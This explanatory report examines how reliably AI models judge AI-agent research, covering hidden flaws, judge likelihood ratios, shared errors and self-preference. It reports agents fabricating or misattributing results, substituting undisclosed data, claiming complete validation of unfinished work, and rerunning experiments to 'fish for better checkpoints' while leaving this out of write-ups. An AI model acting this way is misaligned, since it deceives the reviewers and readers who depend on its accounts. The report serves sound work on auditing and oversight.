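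### When another agent follows the advice

A wrong recommendation would do less harm if the agent carrying it out noticed the mistake. ARTS doesn't rely on its coding agent to catch mistakes, since it tells the agent to implement each proposal as given. Other agents often follow bad advice even without such an instruction.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) added a confident but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks. The suggestion might name the wrong cause of a bug or the wrong file to change, but the original task and its correct solution stayed the same. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant of the five models. Its score fell only from 67.9% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, but from 90.0% to 75.5% on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

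Scores dropped in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For most benchmarks, a model that knew the right answer wrote the misleading suggestions, so a reviewer's honest mistakes might be less persuasive. The suggestions came from a user, and an agent might treat advice from another model differently. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to watch for misleading suggestions, but it prevented only part of the drop in scores.

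## What does a reviewer miss when it sees only the finished report?

In most of the tests so far, the reviewing model received an experiment's output, and sometimes its code. Journal and conference reviewers usually work from just the finished paper, and almost anyone who reads an AI agent's report has only that report. In a 2025 test, a model checking machine-learning papers for four common flaws was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than guessing. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

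### Why a figure can't show where it came from

A figure depends only on the values that somebody plotted. If two experiments give the same values, the figures are identical, however different the experiments were. Suppose a bar chart shows a new method at 87% accuracy and an old one at 84%. Any of these histories could lie behind it:

- The agent trained the new method once and tested it once on unseen data.
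- It trained the method ten times and reported the best run.
- Some of the test data was also in the training data.
- It tried five datasets and kept the one where the new method won.
- The 87% is a real result, but from a different run.

Only the first straightforwardly supports the claim that the new method is better. Even a model with perfect vision couldn't tell the five apart, and a table of the same numbers wouldn't help. The text might explain what happened, but the agent also writes the text, so the reviewer would be relying on the agent's own account.

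Rerunning alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose the new and old methods both average 84%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 87.1%.

### Four flaws in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four such flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two systems that carry out research and write it up. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

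**Choice of benchmark.** The systems had to choose four of 20 test datasets, which the researchers had given random names to hide their difficulty. When The AI Scientist-v2 saw the best known score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs.

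To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no method could score much above 80% or 70% without training on the test data. Neither system trained on it. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 97% or 100%. In these runs it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers didn't always disclose this. When a paper didn't, a reader would have seen a near-perfect score beside a previous best of 70% or 80%, with no way to know that the two came from different data.

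**Misuse of metrics.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The choice was arbitrary, but the researchers found no sign that it favoured the better-looking score.

The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and pick one to develop or report. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist-v2 then picked the experiment with the worst validation results and the best test score 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1%. When a system uses test scores to choose an experiment, the winner's test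 score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data.

### Auditing with and without the records

For each flaw, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects from the two systems, 100 with the flaw and 100 without. When a flaw was rare, they planted it by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added. Its instructions named the flaw to look for and explained how to recognise it.

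| Flaw | Most useful record | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | Log | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | Code | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | Log | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | Log | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

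When Gemini saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so its warnings were almost no help in telling them apart. Its F1 score was 0.48, and rose to 0.75 when it also had the logs and code.

Different flaws probably show up in different records. A log lists every run, so a reviewer can compare it with the paper and see which runs the agent left out. It can also show which datasets and metrics the agent considered. The code shows how the agent divided the data, which is where a leak would appear. But the published comparison added the logs and the code at the same time, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

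The leakage result is also partly due to the experiment's design. To plant a leak, the researchers changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They don't describe changing the paper, so Gemini had no sign of the leak to find there and could only guess. A real leak would usually raise the reported score, which might make a reader suspicious.

### How often papers and files disagree

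A reviewer could do without the records behind a report if agents nearly always reported their work accurately. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each and checked all 117 by hand against the files behind them. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5.

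| Agent | Papers that disagreed with their files | Papers with false or incorrect references | Review score, paper alone (0–10) | Review score, with files (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

The researchers call these disagreements "fabricated results", though the category also covers wrong settings and components that the agent described but never built, as well as numbers that don't match the output. Kimi Code's fabrications were the plainest. It invented results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run.

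An automatic reviewer built at Stanford, which saw only the papers, scored Claude Code well ahead of Codex and slightly above the average human submission to ICLR. The three agents also reviewed all the papers, with access to the code and logs, and scored Claude Code and Codex almost level. The Stanford reviewer could not see that Claude Code's papers disagreed with their code and logs about six times as often as Codex's did.

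The drop in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers and the material both changed. A fair comparison would give the same reviewer both versions of the material, as Luo and colleagues did.

Even an accurate paper can leave out planned work, and a reader without the plan wouldn't know it was missing. In 24% of the projects, the agent's work departed from its plan or from the paper it later wrote, for example because it never ran a planned comparison.

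### Wrong numbers and invented numbers

When the files don't support a number, the agent may have invented it or attached a real result to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to distinguish these cases. They used papers from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. GPT-6 Astra had judged all 135 submissions with access to the files and passed only 21 on research integrity.

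Few of the failures looked like deliberate cheating. Checks that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and checks on whether numbers could be traced failed 38%, but checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1%. In a typical case, the agent wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs when the logs showed 320.

The researchers then looked up 256 individual numbers from 18 of the submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

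- 158 matched the result that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the files, but only as something else.
- 6 didn't appear in the files at all.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misreport real numbers and seldom invent them. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed somewhere in the agent's files, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. In one paper, the accuracy reported for a proposed method belonged to the baseline it was meant to beat. In another, a reported error of 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different run.

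The researchers' own control test casts some doubt on this. They shifted reported numbers by seven in the last digit, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example, and searched the files for the shifted versions. About 87% matched something because the files contain so many numbers, so an invented number would often match by chance too. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 46 would still be likely to match something, and the researchers found matches for 47.

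Some cases are clearly misattributions, such as the baseline's accuracy, where the matching number measures the same quantity. Others look more like coincidence. One paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers may not be inventions, since an agent could have computed them without saving them or copied them from earlier papers. The study gives good evidence that many numbers lacked the right source, but how many were errors and how many were inventions is much less certain.

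### Tracing a number to its run

Since almost any number matches something, searching the files for it is a poor test. This search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a deterministic check that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each match in the files:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the number in the paper)

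Suppose the sentence in the paper has eight relevant words and the entry in the file has six, three of which are also in the sentence. The two contain 11 different words in total, so the score is 3 / √(11 × 8) = 0.32. The check certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of ten slightly altered versions of the number.

The check certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. It is strict and certified only about a quarter of all results. Most of the uncertified results had a proper source, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

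Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the check accepted seven. A plausible match can mislead a model, much as a false caption misleads some models. Requiring both Claude and the check to accept a number worked best. Among numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

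The researchers then ran the check on 99 submissions:

| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity review (of 15) | Average share of numbers certified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 8.2% |
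| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 7.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the integrity review rated it almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the check could certify few of Claude's numbers. The review applied only two or three tracing criteria per paper, so it may have covered little beyond the main results. Some of the uncertified numbers were fine but appeared in crowded sentences, and others were values Claude calculated while writing and never saved. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four submissions.

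### Experiments that shrink without notice

A number can come from the right run and still mislead if that run was not the experiment the report describes. This often happens when an agent runs out of memory or time, or can't download something. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 30 published machine-learning experiments in a framework called ABE-Ralph. The framework gives the agent a written list of requirements, such as the dataset, the training length and the essential parts of the method, and later checks the work against it.

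By the researchers' count, 93% of the runs executed successfully, but only 13 of the 30 were free of problems. The other 17 had one or more of these:

- **Incomplete work (16 runs):** the agent stopped early but claimed a full validation. In one case it tested one of three required configurations.
- **A silent change to the protocol (6 runs):** when an agent couldn't download the trained weights of a summarisation model, it trained the model from scratch, which made the comparison invalid.
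- **A missing method (5 runs):** one system was supposed to retrieve documents and generate answers from them. The generator wouldn't compile, so the agent replaced it with a text lookup, which reached the expected score without any training.
- **A reversed conclusion (4 runs):** the code was correct, but the experiment was too small for the method's advantage to appear, so a simpler method won.
- **A mislabelled entry (2 runs):** the values were right, but the agent saved them under the wrong names.

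The last of these is only a bookkeeping error. The missing method is much more serious, and a reader of the results table would have no reason to suspect it, because the score was as expected.

These rates are rough because they come from 30 runs, and because a run counted as clean only if it passed the framework's own checks. The researchers don't report how often those checks are wrong. Still, the agents took these shortcuts despite having the requirements in writing.

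### Write-ups that leave out the search

Epoch AI, a research group, found a real case of the best-of-ten problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method that would match a recent human invention neither had seen.

Neither got close, but both reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics, while Sol's didn't mention them at all.

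After excluding the gains from reruns, Owen and Bye put Sol's improvement at 35% of the human method's on a generous reading. Because Sol's method slowed training, the figure dropped to 15% at equal training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, were already known, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression.

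### Flaws that a reader can see

A finished report does reveal some serious problems, especially in a study's design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

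The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and the graders found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Even so, these weaknesses were visible in the papers themselves.

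AI reviewers noticed many of these problems too. The agents had sent their drafts for automatic review, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the same weak design. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Better detection would have changed little in these cases, because the agents already had the criticism and didn't act on it.

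### What the records leave undetected

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any AI-generated study, to address flaws that a reader can't see. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that software should record an agent's work automatically as it happens. A human scientist can answer questions and has a reputation to lose, whereas an agent's account of its own reasoning may not match what it did.

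The case for access is strong, but the auditor in Luo and colleagues' test still missed 22% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects. If a reviewer ran all four checks and their errors were independent, about 77% of papers with none of the flaws would receive at least one warning (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73). A newer model would probably do better, but nobody has repeated this test with one.

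Reviewers with the same records can also reach different verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity review on 30 of the submissions. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. Each model was fairly consistent when it judged the same paper again, so the difference wasn't just chance. The researchers didn't settle the disputed cases, so we don't know which model was more accurate. Each model also reviewed some papers written by agents that ran on that same model.

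Records only show what somebody saved. If an agent deletes its failed runs, or does them somewhere the log doesn't cover, the remaining files may match the paper completely. An agent that can edit its own logs could also make them match the paper, as Luo and colleagues did by hand when they planted leaks.

Finally, a complete and honest record can describe a bad experiment. In the simulation of graphene growth that left out the gas density, a reviewer could have traced every point on the methane curve to the saved output without finding the error.

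## How much is a model's approval worth as evidence?

An approval is evidence that a result is sound only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a sound result than a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the result is sound by the ratio of those two approval rates. For a judge of physics animations in a February 2026 study, the ratio was about 10, enough to raise a 50% chance that a result is sound to about 91%. For a judge that approves nearly everything, the ratio is close to 1, so its approval barely changes the odds.

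### From an approval to a probability

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds that a result is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Reading the bar as "given", Bayes' rule states:

P(sound | approve) = P(approve | sound) × P(sound) / P(approve)

The same formula holds with "faulty" in place of "sound". Dividing one by the other cancels P(approve) and leaves:

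odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | sound) / P(approve | faulty)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a reviewer must either approve or reject, the ratio equals (1 − false alarm rate) / (false acceptance rate).

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the counts needed to work out how much a model's approval is worth as evidence. Language models wrote code for short animations, such as a ball leaving a ramp. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model from 2025, then answered several true-or-false questions about each video and approved it only if every answer was "true". Two people labelled the same 2,136 videos, all made with code from DeepSeek-R1.

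| | People passed the video | People failed the video |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 613 | 108 |
| Judge rejected | 152 | 1,263 |

The judge approved 613 of the 765 good videos (80.1%) and 108 of the 1,371 bad ones (7.9%). That is a likelihood ratio of 10.2, so approval multiplies the odds that a result is sound by 10.2. If half of all results are sound, an approved result has a 91% chance of being sound. That chance is 72% if 20% of results are sound. If only 5% are sound, it is 35%, so an approved result is still more likely to be faulty than sound. The judge rejected 19.9% of the good videos and 92.1% of the bad ones, a ratio of 0.22, so a rejection lowers a 50% chance of being sound to 18%.

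Wang and colleagues emphasise a different number, the 87.8% of videos on which the judge and the people agreed. Agreement is harder to use because it depends on how many results are bad. It was 100% for a small untrained model whose animations all failed, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored the same. When the same Qwen model saw only the code, it agreed with the people 69.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for rejecting every video.

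### Judges that approve almost everything

The same calculation works for other reviewers. The two Gemini rows below use the rates from Luo and colleagues' audit of AI-written papers, and the last row is a best case for a lenient judge.

| Reviewer | Approves if sound | Approves if faulty | Ratio | 50% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, watching the video | 80% | 8% | 10.2 | 91% | 72% |
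| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper with logs and code | 70% | 22% | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reading the code only | 35% | 12% | 2.9 | 75% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper alone | 56% | 53% | 1.1 | 51% | 21% |
| Lenient judge, best case | 100% | 75% | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", in which models accept correct outputs but rarely reject wrong ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research on this bias that found judges rejecting fewer than 25% of bad outputs. Such a judge approves more than 75% of bad outputs, so even if it approved every good one, the ratio of its approval rates for good and bad outputs could not exceed 1.33. Its rejections would be stronger evidence than its approvals. If it approved 96% of sound results and 75% of faulty ones, a rejection would lower the probability that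 a result is sound from 50% to 14%.

A careless prompt can make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers about videos after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, it approved 86% of the answers on one dataset, although human consensus accepted only 56.5%. The judge must therefore have approved at least 29.5 of every 43.5 bad answers, which limits the likelihood ratio of its approval to about 1.5. Examples skewed towards rejection had no matching effect. A likelihood ratio therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and has to be measured again if the prompt changes.

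The two approval rates also help with whole batches of results. Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound results and 30% of faulty ones, and half the batch is sound. It will approve 60% of the batch (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%). Anyone who knows the rates can work backwards:

share sound = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from human-labeled cases and correcting the score in this way. No correction works for a judge that approves everything, because its approval rate is 100% regardless of how many results are correct.

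### How little a small test settles

Few of the tests of scientific reviewers are large enough to pin these rates down. GPT-5.5's 14 detections out of 16 planted simulation faults give a rate of 87.5%, but a reviewer with a somewhat different true rate could easily have had the same result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well:

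(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 of 16, the interval runs from 64% to 97%.

The false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. If a reviewer approved 90% of sound results, its likelihood ratio would then be between 2.5 and 26, and its approval would raise a 50% chance that a result is sound to somewhere between 71% and 96%. GPT-5.5 did worse than that, approving none of the four sound cases. The interval for its approval rate on sound results runs from 0% to 49%, so its likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 14. At the low end, an approval would be evidence against the result.

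Small tests can still reveal large differences. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, working alone, accepted 12 of 13 detectable faults. The interval for its false acceptance rate is 67% to 99%, so it almost certainly misses most faults of that kind.

Showing that a reviewer is good takes more cases. To establish with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 5% of faulty results, it would have to catch all 59 faults in a 59-fault test. The animation study's estimate is much more precise because it used 1,371 bad videos, and its ratio has an interval of about 8.5 to 12. The true uncertainty is larger because the videos came in groups of up to eight from the same scenario. All of these intervals also assume that the tested faults resemble those a reviewer will see in practice.

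### Why agreement with people isn't correctness

In the animation study, "sound" means that two doctoral students in computer vision thought the video matched its description. They judged visible motion and did not check equations. They agreed on 87% of the videos and settled the rest by discussion. The ratio of 10 therefore measures how well an approval predicts their opinion. Suppose one in five animations that look right contains an error that neither viewers nor the judge can detect. If an approval makes a video 91% likely to look right, the video is only 73% likely to be correct.

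In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to simulate scenes from computer graphics papers, such as falling cloth or rising smoke, and measured both appearance and physics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20 frames from each video, and separate code tested the underlying numbers against physical laws. The model's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.730 on 231 videos. Experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.624, but on only 40 videos. The 95% interval for that figure is about 0.39 to 0.78, so it is unclear whether the model agrees with an expert better than another expert does.

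Either way, the experts saw the same 20 frames. In one test, a simulated chain of billiard balls scored 99.5 out of 100 for appearance but failed the momentum check completely, because the change in the balls' total momentum didn't match the recorded outside forces. The program may have moved the balls correctly but recorded the forces wrongly. In another test, a sheet of cloth draped convincingly over an obstacle, but in the numerical data parts of it were turned inside out and passed through the obstacle. An expert looking at the frames would probably have approved both, and the judge would have been credited with agreeing.

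A correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that scored every output 20 points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still approve too many outputs. So nobody can convert a correlation into a likelihood ratio without the counts of approvals and rejections.

In *InteractScience*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), models wrote interactive web pages that demonstrate scientific ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged screenshots of the pages against a reference image and a checklist, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with experts' scores, though on only 30 outputs. Automated tests clicked the buttons and moved the sliders to check whether the pages responded correctly. For the four models that Chen and colleagues examined, Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.31 with the test results. The two methods measure different things by design, so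 the low correlation doesn't mean that Gemini judged the screenshots badly, but a user who took its approval to mean that the page worked would often be wrong.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating a review seems like a cheap way to get stronger evidence. If two reviews each have a ratio of 10 and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 100, and a 50% chance becomes 99%. If the second review always repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. Real reviews fall in between, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, shows where. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. A common formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

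effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeatedly asked models which of two answers was better, with some randomness in the output. For Qwen3 models, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were worth about 1.0 independent votes. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, and five votes were worth 1.3 to 1.4. A formula that included the correlation predicted the accuracy of the majority vote to within about two percentage points, whereas assuming independence typically missed by eight or nine. This is stronger evidence than the paper's own example, its smallest model, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. That model was wrong more than half the time with one vote, so adding independent votes would have made the majority less accurate,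 not much more accurate.

Consistency is weak evidence of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which students asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the same graduate-level science questions 50 times each. The majority answer was wrong 52% of the time across all questions, and 48% of the time when at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed. Strong agreement therefore raised the odds that the majority answer was correct by a factor of only about 1.2. Jiang and colleagues found that their judge's scores hardly changed over five repeats. This rules out much random noise, but a judge that made the same mistake five times would look equally stable.

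### Asking a different model

Models trained by different companies can make the same mistakes, so a second model's approval adds less evidence than an independent review would. In September, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes worth 1.4 independent ones. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the usual error rate.

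These figures can be used to calculate how much a second opinion adds. The usual error rate must be about 8.3% (64% / 7.7), so a single judge's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.917 / 0.083 = 11. If both answers were initially equally likely to be better, that choice is right 92% of the time. A second judge agrees with the first in 96.7% of cases where the first is right and 64% of cases where it is wrong. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.967 / 0.64 = 1.5, which raises the probability that the choice is right from 92% to 94%. If the judges' errors were independent, agreement would raise it to 99%.

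Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges were predicted to be right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

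Some of this shared error may come from the answer keys. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, even on sentences where people disagreed a lot. When the majority answer is doubtful, sensible judges can all be marked wrong on the same sentence. Hard questions also cause shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for other leading models, the average correlation among six leading judges fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, so difficulty explained only part of the overlap.

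It's unclear how much it helps to use a reviewer model from a different company. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which may be why switching between the leading companies' models helps so little.

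Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of only 0.07). Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different companies. A weak judge's errors can be independent because it makes many mistakes that stronger judges don't. None of these studies used plots or simulation results, so the exact correlations may differ for those.

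### When the reviewer and the author are related

Shared errors are especially harmful when the reviewing model also produced the work. A model that misunderstands an equation when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing the result. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that a check by a model from a different family often helps more than a check by the same model or another in its family. As models get stronger, they get better at checking other families' work and worse at checking their own.

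This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore stresses controlling for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answers themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in judges that take images, and signs that Qwen-based models favour related models.

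Self-preference lowers the value of an approval if it makes a judge more forgiving of faults in its own work. Suppose a judge approves 90% of other models' sound results and 10% of their faulty ones, a ratio of 9. If it approves 95% of its own sound results and 30% of its own faulty ones, the ratio drops to 3.2. A ratio measured on other models' work would then greatly overstate the value of an approval in a system like the one in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, where one Claude model criticises another's experiments.

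The bias could also affect *WorldSolver*, where GPT-5.6 Sol judged the videos and came first among the seven agents, with 48.7 points to Claude Opus 5's 46.7. Appearance counts for half of the score, so a bonus of about five points for its own videos would explain the whole lead. The judge saw only rendered frames, not code, so it had less of its own style to favour. But the comparison with human experts pools all the agents, so it can't rule out a bonus of that size.

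## Which checks should not be left to a model?

A model can choose which checks to run, write the code for them and explain the results. But if a calculation can determine whether a result is sound, the check should use that calculation rather than a model's reading of a plot. Models share many of their errors, and some faults never show in a plot. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate language model training. The system found 61 problems in September and October 2026. In 32 of these, the loss kept falling and no error message appeared, and at least 16 of the 32 were in runs that had passed the checks on their overall behaviour.

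### Five independent checks

| Check | What somebody does | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Runs the code on a case with an exact solution | Wrong signs, missing terms, wrong units | Faults in parts of the code that the simple case doesn't use |
| Refinement | Repeats the run with smaller cells or time steps | Steps that are too coarse, a badly coded numerical method | A wrong equation, solved accurately |
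| Balance | Adds up what enters, leaves and accumulates | Leaks, missing terms, unfinished runs | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
| Recomputation | Calculates plotted values again from the saved data | Invented numbers, mislabelled quantities | Bad data, plotted faithfully |
| Rerun with one change | Changes only the suspected cause | A wrong diagnosis | A change that compensates for the fault without removing it |

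In the simulation of graphene growth, a methane balance with the reaction switched off would have exposed the missing gas density at once. But the assistants might have left the density out of the check as well as the equation, and the faulty check would then have passed. The value of a balance therefore depends on the person who defines it, who needs to work from a source other than the code under test.

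A rerun also needs to isolate the change being tested. For the plate with a hole, switching to L-BFGS confirmed little because the researcher changed other things at the same time. If results vary between runs, each version needs several runs.

### A refinement test with numbers

The equation u′ = −u, with u = 1 at the start, describes steady decay, and its exact solution at time 1 is e^(−1) ≈ 0.36788. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve it numerically, multiplies u by (1 − h) at every step of size h. A second programmer might type the decay rate as 0.9 instead of 1.

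| Step size h | Correct equation | Rate typed as 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34868 | 0.38942 |
| 0.05 | 0.35849 | 0.39817 |
| 0.025 | 0.36323 | 0.40241 |
| Estimated limit | 0.36798 | 0.40665 |

In the first column, the answer changes by 0.00981 and then by 0.00475. Euler's method is first-order, which means that halving the step roughly halves the error, so each change should be about half the one before. It is (the ratio is 2.07). For a method of order p, the error still left in the finest run is about:

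(finest answer − next finest answer) / (2^p − 1)

With p = 1, the estimated error is 0.00475, and the true error is 0.00465. Without using the exact solution, we can add this estimate to the finest answer to get the last row, which for the correct equation is within 0.0001 of the true value.

The second column passes the refinement test equally well, with a ratio of 2.06, but converges to an answer 10.5% too high. The test measures how accurately the code solves its equation, even if that equation is wrong. Comparing the result with the exact solution would reveal the typing error.

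The ratio can also expose a bug in how the method was coded. With a second-order method, each change should be a quarter of the one before, so a ratio of 2 would mean something in the code was wrong, even though the answers were settling down. Two runs can't show this because they give only one change, and CFD Forge compared only two meshes for its supersonic step. A third mesh can take much more computation, since halving the cell size in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and often requires twice as many time steps. Near a shock, even a correct second-order method converges more slowly, so somebody has to know which ratio to expect.

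### Tracing every curve to data and code

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, asked agents to reproduce figures from 60 published papers. The judge was a model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it had to follow an evidence trail. After each attempt it received the code, logs, saved data and report, along with a list of criteria that the agent had never seen. It then went through these steps:

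1. Check that every required curve is present over the required range.
2. Trace the plotted values to the saved data, and the data to the code that produced them.
3. Compare the code with the prescribed method and settings.
4. Compare the saved numbers with the expected values and their tolerances.

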